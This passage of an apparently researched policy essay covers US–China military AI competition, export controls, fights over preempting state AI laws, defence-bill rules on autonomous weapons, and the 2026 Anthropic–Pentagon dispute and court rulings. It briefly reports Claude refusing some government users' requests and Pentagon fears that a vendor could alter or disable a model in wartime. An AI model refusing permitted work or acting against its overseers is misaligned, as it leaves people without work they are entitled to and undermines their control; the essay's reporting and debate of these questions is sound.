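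Chinese developers have had a simpler option, renting chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to limit this. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. If they are right, how fast Chinese developers can improve their models depends a good deal on chips, and the gap could widen in 2027. The rule is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

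Chips matter much less for using a model that already exists. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to do research with two open models. The larger was a version of DeepSeek with 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At the usual two bytes each, the parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so the model fits on two H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Serving thousands of officers at once would take many more chips, but Huawei's could do much of that work. Export controls can therefore delay the PLA's next model far more easily than they can stop it from using one it already has.

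Critics of the controls often say they target the wrong companies. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) argues that the companies behind China's most advanced models are civilian, with "little or no links" to the military. The procurement records weaken this objection, because the PLA can use an open model whether or not its developer has such links. The House committees also report, with "moderate confidence", a channel between Zhipu and a PLA cyber intelligence unit, whose associates had visited the company several times.

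### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Governments that can't see inside a rival's armed forces have greatly overestimated and underestimated their strength. In July 1955, Soviet bombers flew over Moscow at an air show, and Western observers counted far more than the Soviet Union probably had, apparently because the same aircraft flew past twice. American analysts then estimated how many bombers Soviet factories could build and predicted as many as 800 heavy bombers by 1960. Congress gave the air force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. The Soviet Union ended up with fewer than 200. From July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet airfields and found few of the bombers that analysts had expected.

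The "missile gap" followed after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957. American intelligence then thought the Soviets might have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, a new National Intelligence Estimate, made with the help of satellite photographs, put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, fewer than the United States had. The United States went ahead with its build-up anyway, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up.

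This is threat inflation, and current evidence about the PLA could easily lead to more of it. A procurement request, like an estimate of factory capacity, shows what a rival might have one day. The people who interpret such evidence may also have a stake in the conclusion, as the air force did in 1956 when it wanted bombers, and as some American firms do today because they want lighter regulation. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) states flatly that China intends to cheat on any AI treaty, based mostly on China's record on trade agreements and the conduct of Germany and the Soviet Union under earlier treaties. That evidence is a good reason to demand verification, but it can't establish what China intends.

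Underestimating a closed rival can be just as dangerous. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely test its first atomic bomb in 1953, but the test came in August 1949. In 1965, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said Soviet leaders had stopped trying to match America's missile numbers. About five years later, the Soviet Union had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for two decades.

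Military AI is harder to count than bombers or missiles, though perhaps not germ weapons. A U-2 could photograph a bomber on a runway, but aerial photographs can't show which model is on a military server or whether a drone's software waits for a person to approve the target. Estimates of Chinese military AI could therefore stay wrong for longer than those behind the missile gap did, and they could be too high or too low.

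Premise 3 is probably right about China for a broad restriction on military AI. The PLA is buying military AI too widely, and Xi has backed it too publicly, for an American law alone to change China's course. The premise is less convincing for narrow rules that China's leaders might want for their own reasons. The Party has always insisted on controlling its army's most important decisions, and Wang (2026) recalls in *Could military AI use be on the agenda* that China and the United States reached an understanding in 2024 that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

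## How has military competition been used against AI laws?

Opponents of AI regulation tell American legislators that China's army won't wait while they regulate AI, whether or not that is true. Since 2025, they have used this argument in one federal fight after another, and have lost more of those fights than one might expect. Security concerns have also led the government to impose controls that AI companies didn't want.

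### The ten-year bar on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters presented the moratorium partly as a way to beat China. Arbel and Tokson quote a trade association leader who called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements that warned "we can't let China get the upper hand". In a statement quoted by StateScoop, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington think tank, said America was in "a global race with countries like China" and shouldn't burden its AI companies with conflicting state rules.

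Companies had a simpler reason to support the moratorium, which would have spared them the cost of complying with different laws in different states. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* describes this as the backers' main focus. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made much the same complaint to Senator Cruz at a hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta.

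The military argument was weak for most of the laws at stake. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Senator Maria Cantwell, who helped lead the opposition to the moratorium, defended state rules on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. A ban on fake robocalls is unlikely to leave the Pentagon with worse targeting software. A strict law on frontier models could delay a model that the armed forces wanted to buy, but in July 2025 neither California nor New York had enacted its law on these models. The moratorium would have blocked such laws in advance, so its supporters could at least argue that they were preventing future harm to the military.

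According to Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, Cruz and fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn negotiated a shorter moratorium, but the compromise collapsed. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. The moratorium had more support than that margin suggests, since even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had failed. The budget bill then passed 51–50, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, so Republican leaders had almost no room to lose votes over AI.

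The decisive objections came from a handful of Republicans. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that they worried about deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments. They could object on these grounds without denying that China was a threat. Cantwell even said that removing the moratorium would give the Senate time to write a national framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership in AI".

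### Later attempts and the White House Accord

Republican leaders tried again in late 2025, when they considered adding an override of state AI laws to the defence bill for fiscal year 2026. A defence bill is a natural place to make a security argument and one of the few bills that Congress passes every year. But members of both parties strongly opposed the override, and MeriTalk reported that negotiators left it out despite President Trump's support. Trump wrote on social media that "We are beating ALL COUNTRIES at this point in the race", but that the lead wouldn't last if 50 states could make their own rules.

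On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but this one made it riskier for states to pass and defend AI laws.

The next attempt to override state laws was shorter than the earlier ten-year proposal and, unlike it, offered federal rules in exchange. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft, which Representatives Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. It would override state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers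 propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, adds that it would write existing federal AI programmes into law. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

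Voluntary terms fit the administration's general approach. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and calls for less red tape. But China may not be the reason the Accord is voluntary, since the companies would presumably have preferred voluntary terms anyway and Congress had repeatedly failed to agree on a law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes another idea circulating in September. Such an exemption could let competing developers make agreements, for instance on safety tests, that antitrust law might otherwise forbid.

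### How much did the argument matter?

Meta reported spending about $24.4 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and OpenAI about $1.8 million, but these figures don't show how often their lobbyists mentioned China when discussing AI laws. American lobbyists must report every quarter who pays them, how much, and which issues they raise, but not what they argue.

Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* reports that Meta spent over $85 million on a campaign by the American Edge Project, an advocacy group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The AI Now Institute traces the argument to earlier fights over three proposals that were not mainly about weapons: a federal data-protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability.

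The journalist Shakeel Hashim told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists talk about China so much "because it works". The investor Marc Andreessen has said that officials in Washington become less keen on regulation once he brings up China. These accounts suggest the argument works, but Andreessen opposes regulation and may overrate his own persuasiveness. Lobbyists can also keep using an argument because their clients like it, and a politician who already dislikes regulation may cite China as the most respectable reason for opposing it.

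Companies also change their arguments to suit the audience. Against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of frontier models, they relied widely on economic arguments about innovation, whereas national security arguments are especially effective in Washington. A company whose objection changes with the audience probably has more than one reason for objecting. But a sincere lobbyist might make the same switch, because Congress is responsible for defence and California's legislature isn't.

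Chip exports are a better test because the security argument there conflicts with what some powerful companies want. Nvidia would like to sell more chips to China, while many in Congress fear that those chips will help the Chinese military. In December 2025, negotiators dropped a measure from the defence bill that would have made chipmakers offer their products to American customers first. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three measures on chip exports to the next year's bill, and Beijing denounced them (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia and its competitor AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the measures, according to Mills (2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*).

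The text released on 8 December would nonetheless further restrict China's access to AI chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, link the measures' momentum to a scandal involving a former executive of the data-centre company Megaspeed. American officials accuse the former executive of having links to Chinese intelligence, but China denies this.

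The China argument got further against Nvidia's opposition than the override of state laws did with support from Microsoft and Meta. That is hard to explain if the argument is only a cover for business interests. There are very few cases, and the scandal may have mattered as much as the argument. But they suggest that many legislators take the security concern seriously and don't think it justifies every law that companies want.

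People who think the concern about military competition is correct can point out that it has never been limited to industry. In 2021, a national commission on AI warned that the United States would probably lose its leadership to China within a decade if it didn't act. The commission's chair, former Google head Eric Schmidt, later founded a company that develops attack drones. His financial interest is a reason to check the warning, but it doesn't make it false. The Biden administration also treated AI as a security matter and restricted chip exports, while requiring American developers to report on safety. The Chinese military's purchases show that it is interested in military AI.

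People can accept all this without opposing regulation. Dario Amodei has warned that authoritarian governments could use AI to gain military dominance, and he also argued publicly against the ten-year moratorium. The advertisements didn't address the useful question of whether a particular law would slow something the armed forces need.

### Rules for the armed forces themselves

In June 2026, with the Iran war still recent, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill included AI rules that bind the military directly, even though one would expect the argument from military competition to be most effective against such rules. The Arms Control Association reports that the text largely followed a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee sent the whole defence bill to the Senate by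 18 votes to 9.

Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy pilot, added the requirement of "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force to the defense bill. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, explain that it would effectively override part of Trump's June memorandum on updating Directive 3000.09. The memorandum also told the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI. Kelly still voted against the bill because of its $1.15 trillion cost and what he saw as a lack of transparency about the war.

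The committee adopted the mildest version of several proposals. Its ban covers AI in nuclear launch decisions but not in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed including. Software could therefore still choose the missiles' targets if a person ordered the launch. The protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses, which might help engineers fix a fault before it killed anyone.

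Enforcement is a weak point in the draft. It relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to run the required tests, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave too few staff to do the work.

The House passed its version on 22 July. Basumallik and colleagues report that the House committee's text would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The new policy would have to preserve "existing human command responsibility" and include procedures to identify the people who authorise, supervise and end an attack. The Senate version sets much more detailed minimum requirements, but it doesn't address the directive's waiver for urgent military need, so it is unclear whether that waiver would survive. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could make strict rules expire after one or two years unless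 it renews them, which would limit the military harm from a mistake.

The concern about speed also appears in defence legislation. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon, when setting security requirements for its AI contractors, to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of "slowing down" development. A House Armed Services Committee draft for 2027 includes a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, alongside sections on reporting AI incidents and updating weapons policy.

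In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include robust limits in the final defense bill. The negotiated text of 8 December runs to more than 4,000 pages, and the Senate Armed Services Committee did not list the AI provisions when it announced the text's release. The first two titles of the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include sections on autonomy in unmanned ships and on drone units, but none of their headings mentions human judgment, nuclear launch or surveillance. Rules on those subjects may still appear later in the text, since the House committee's draft put its section on autonomous weapons much further on, under cyberspace. Shepardson and Freifeld wrote that the House could vote that week. None of these rules binds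 the Pentagon until both chambers pass the bill and it becomes law.

### Do rivals' weapons change public opinion?

Politicians have more reason to mention military rivals if doing so changes voters' minds. Michael Horowitz tested this in two survey experiments on Americans for *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), giving randomly chosen groups different information and comparing their answers. Respondents were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons after reading that other countries or armed groups were doing so. They were also much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops.

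Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found a weaker effect in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). A message about the need to stay ahead of China in AI barely changed the views of respondents who saw it, while a message about the dangers of an arms race reduced support for investing more in military AI. On average, respondents weakly favoured both more investment and more cooperation with China. The two studies used different questions, so their results don't contradict each other. A concrete report that an enemy is building a particular weapon may be more alarming than a general appeal to stay ahead, especially for people who already assume the country is competing with China.

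In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found that Americans' attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether they believed the weapons made more mistakes than human-operated systems. A government seeking public support for such weapons might therefore gain as much from publishing good test results as from talking about China.

All three studies asked about military AI, so they provide little evidence on whether fear of China makes people oppose laws on civilian AI. A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt funds, is more relevant. In that survey, 80% of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, and only 9% preferred speed. The question did not describe a specific military loss, and doing so might have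 changed some answers. But the result helps explain why senators could vote against the moratorium without much fear of looking weak on China.

### When security is a reason for control

The strictest American intervention against an AI company so far came from an administration that opposes state AI laws. The June 2026 executive order on frontier models asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Officials could use that time to check the models for dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in power station software, and to repair those flaws before an enemy exploited them. The order called this access voluntary and stated that it created no licensing requirement.

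The Commerce Department went further on 12 June with the export-control order that cut off Anthropic's two newest models. The department needed no new law from Congress, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. An online service has no easy way to check every user's nationality, which helps explain why Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. OpenAI later limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

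Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. No statute requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, but the government expects to see models first and has shown that it can take one off the market. A developer that has spent billions of dollars on a model is therefore unlikely to release it over the government's objections. Export-control decisions are also largely exempt from the ordinary court review of government agencies, so a company that thinks an order is unreasonable has fewer ways to challenge it.

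The administration's position can be consistent. State laws mostly restrict developers to protect consumers, whereas export controls are meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from rivals, so someone who cares only about military advantage might oppose state laws and support export controls. But the June order also caused the kind of loss the administration warned of when it opposed state laws, because it took the models away from Americans for weeks, including those who could have used them to repair their own software.

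A licensing law would normally set out what a developer must prove, how long officials can take to decide and how to appeal. The informal system gives officials more freedom to respond to a new danger, but it makes planning harder for companies and oversight harder for Congress. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the government was still keeping the details of its framework secret in early November.

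## Why did the Pentagon reject a supplier's limits, and what followed?

Limits on military AI can also come from the company that sells it. In early 2026 Anthropic insisted on two conditions for the Pentagon's use of Claude, both much narrower than any national law on AI. The Pentagon rejected the conditions, declared the company a security risk and turned to Anthropic's competitors.

### The January strategy

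On 9 January 2026 Hegseth sent senior commanders and officials a six-page AI strategy. In it, the Department of War (2026) describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future", and Hegseth concludes that speed wins. He therefore orders the Pentagon to be able to deploy suppliers' latest models within 30 days of their public release, and to treat this as a main criterion when it buys AI. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The strategy lists testing and certification as possible barriers, along with slow hiring and contracting.

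The strategy doesn't mention Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, but the board could presumably waive parts of the directive, since it is a policy rather than a statute.

Hegseth also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The clause lets the Pentagon use a supplier's AI for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's own policy forbids it. American law doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so a supplier that accepts the clause can't prohibit the Pentagon from using its AI in them.

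### Anthropic's two limits

Most of what outsiders know about the negotiations comes from the undisputed facts Judge Rita Lin set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

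Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked the company to drop its remaining restrictions. Anthropic dropped all but two of them, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or for mass surveillance of Americans.

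Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. That objection might disappear as models improve, but its objection to mass surveillance could become stronger, because a better model would be better at surveillance. The company argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain one person's location records, purchases and online posts, but only software could combine such data into profiles of millions of people.

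Anthropic had to rely on the Pentagon to keep to the limits in their written agreement. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

The limits probably had little immediate military effect. Terminal guidance on Ukrainian drones, for instance, doesn't require a large language model. But the limit on autonomous warfare might have hindered later work. One of the strategy's seven flagship projects, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it, so fully automating one could easily have broken Anthropic's terms.

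### The deadline and the ban

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged draft contract language for three months. At an in-person meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

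Hegseth threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from the Pentagon and its contractors, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the Pentagon would be treating Claude as too dangerous to use in one case and as essential in the other.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

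The war against Iran began the following day, while the Maven targeting system still used Claude. The military later confirmed that it had used AI in the war, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, but did not name Claude. If Hegseth really feared sabotage, it was strange to keep Claude in a targeting system during a war. But the Pentagon's difficulty in removing Claude also shows why it might worry about depending on a supplier that objects to some uses of its product.

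Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the ban to defence contractors' work for the Pentagon.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a technical "safety layer". In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called this layer "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract. If the layer works, OpenAI may have kept some protection while giving the Pentagon the wording it wanted.

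In May, the Pentagon reached agreements for its classified networks with OpenAI and seven other companies, including Google, which had left Project Maven in 2018. Hegseth's strategy required the "any lawful use" clause in such contracts by July, so all eight presumably accepted it. Not all of them compete directly with Anthropic, since Oracle, for example, mainly sells databases and computing services.

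### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic authority. Voters elect the president and Congress, but they didn't elect Amodei. If a supplier can forbid a lawful operation, the country's military options depend partly on the opinions of whoever runs the supplier. People who like Anthropic's limits might object if another company refused to let its software help defend Taiwan.

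Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, presents this argument from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Thayer, who filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the federal appeals court in Washington, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a company supplies essential software but keeps control over its lawful uses, because commanders then can't be sure what the software will do for them.

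Vague limits could make that uncertainty worse. Officers might have to decide in the middle of an operation whether a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" covers a program that assigns targets to a swarm of drones. Michael said Anthropic's leaders stated at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. A warship's crew with 50 seconds to stop incoming missiles could not do that.

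Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use. Still, a commander could reasonably wonder what the company would do if it objected to a future use.

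Anthropic's best reply is that it never asked for control over operations. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate their terms. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company's warnings about autonomous warfare concerned weaknesses in a product it had trained and tested. Few people would accuse an aircraft manufacturer of trying to control air force operations if it warned that a wing could break above a certain speed.

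The comparison with an aircraft doesn't apply to surveillance, because the software might work perfectly there. Anthropic's objection to surveillance was about rights, and Congress and the courts have a better claim than a company to settle questions of rights for the whole country. But a company can still decline to take part, just as a printer can refuse to produce a government's lawful propaganda without claiming a veto over what the government prints elsewhere.

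These arguments are partly compatible. Both sides were entitled to walk away, Anthropic by losing the contract rather than accepting the clause and the Pentagon by looking for a supplier without these limits. But neither argument explains why the Pentagon had to designate the company a security risk, the decision the two sides went to court over.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth used two laws that let the government exclude suppliers who might interfere with its systems. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, and differences in the laws' wording affected the results.

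| | Defence procurement law (section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
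| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, denied it a fair process beforehand and misused the procurement law. The official justification was a four-page memo from Michael, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. In court, the government largely abandoned that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It instead cited a lack of trust in Anthropic, which Michael had linked to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

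Lin also thought officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, and Michael was still negotiating the day after the designation. By April the government was discussing cybersecurity work involving Anthropic's new model, Mythos. According to press reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

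The ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and Lin wrote that the Pentagon may pick whichever AI supplier it likes. Lin also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential, and in April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case continued. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's comparison between a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company and judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation.

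The court's decision depended on whether a supplier can "manipulate" its own product while acting honestly, and the majority held that it can. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something skilfully, and "deny" to mean declining to allow. On that reading, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks can be a supply-chain risk, even if it acts openly and with good intentions.

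The majority also answered Anthropic's point that it could not switch Claude off remotely. An installed copy of Claude stays the same, but the Pentagon will want newer versions, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves. The judges said the Pentagon can't rely on AI "trapped in amber". Claude had previously refused some government users' requests, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. In the example Lin describes, the user was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped resolve the problem.

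The point about newer versions is sound, but it applies to every AI developer, since OpenAI and Google also decide how their next models will behave. Anthropic differed in having named the uses it would not allow. That might make a refusal more likely, but it also makes a refusal easier to plan for. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before approving it, so it could have kept an older version or changed suppliers if a new model refused necessary work.

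The two rulings' readings of the laws are compatible, since the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's interpretation of the narrower law. They conflict more directly on free speech. Katsas and Rao found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company campaigned for AI regulation. Lin gave more weight to Hegseth's and Trump's public attacks and to the memo's complaints about the press. She also noted that the Pentagon had accepted similar limits for two years without treating Anthropic as a danger.

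In her dissent from the D.C. Circuit's decision, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson pointed out that "manipulate" appears in the 2018 law beside "sabotage" and "maliciously". She concluded that Congress meant deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a supplier openly enforcing its contract. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

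On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the rehearing. Morse bases the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

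### A company that restricted alone

In one respect, the dispute resembled a Prisoner's Dilemma. Anthropic kept its limits, its competitors apparently accepted the terms it had refused, and the Pentagon could still use their models for both purposes Anthropic had ruled out. Anthropic's restraint hurt the company without necessarily preventing either use. Opponents of regulation predict much the same for a country that restricts its military AI when others don't.

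But most of the losses Anthropic feared came from the Pentagon's punishment, not from losing the contract. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, while Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the ban. The size of these potential losses is a poor guide to what a country would lose by restricting its own weapons, because no customer has this kind of power over a state. If Congress limited autonomous weapons, China might gain a military advantage, but it could not order American companies to stop doing business with the Pentagon.

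Military competition also explains the clause better than it explains the punishment. The January strategy justifies quick, unrestricted access to AI by describing a race. But when Trump and Hegseth announced the ban, they complained about ideology and arrogance and didn't mention China. If the Pentagon had cared only about speed, it could have kept Claude for the many uses Anthropic allowed and bought another model for the rest. Instead it took on the considerable work of replacing Claude on classified networks.

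A law binding every supplier would have changed the negotiation. On 24 February Hegseth could tell Amodei that other companies had no such objections. If Congress had already forbidden both uses, OpenAI and Google could not have offered them either, and Anthropic would not have lost business to them by refusing. The "any lawful use" clause would also have excluded both uses, since it covers only what the law permits.

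An agreement among the developers might have had a similar effect, and the idea had some support inside the companies. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But their employers signed with the Pentagon, and a joint refusal might have broken antitrust law.

An American law would not bind suppliers in China, which matters much more for Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare than for its limit on mass surveillance of Americans. Without that surveillance, the United States might miss some foreign spies, but it would be at little disadvantage against a rival army. A limit on autonomous warfare could be a greater disadvantage, at least once language models are reliable enough that an army would want to use them for it.

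## Do armed forces gain by skipping safeguards?

Anthropic wanted to keep Claude out of autonomous warfare partly because it thought the model wasn't reliable enough. In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War took the general position that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Many opponents of regulation likewise assume that fewer rules mean more capability. This is true under some conditions, which simple arithmetic can roughly identify.

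### When does skipping a test pay?

Suppose an army can field a new system now or test it first. Testing costs the army whatever good the system would have done in the meantime. Skipping the test exposes people to any fault until somebody notices it in the field and fixes it. Fielding the system at once is better when

*B* × *d* > *E* × *t*

where *B* is the monthly benefit of a system that works properly, *d* is the delay in months, *E* is the monthly harm from the fault, and *t* is the number of months it takes to find and fix the fault in use.

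For example, suppose new air-defence software would save ten soldiers a month but has an undetected fault that would kill four people a month. Testing the software first would take three months, and 30 soldiers it could have saved would die in that time. If the army would otherwise notice and fix the fault after five months of use, the fault would kill 20 people, so the army should field the software now. If noticing and fixing it would take a year, the fault would kill 48 people, so the army should test first.

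The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that *t* can be short. Its strategy calls for "continuous field experimentation", with feedback within days. This makes sense for a guidance module on a $500 drone, because a unit that flies 50 of them a week will soon notice if they keep missing. The approach is much less suited to faults that are rare, hard to see or catastrophic. Nine months after the strike on the school in Minab, outsiders still couldn't tell whether anyone had fixed the cause. Nuclear crises are too rare and dangerous for an army to learn through repeated experience that its software gives bad advice in them.

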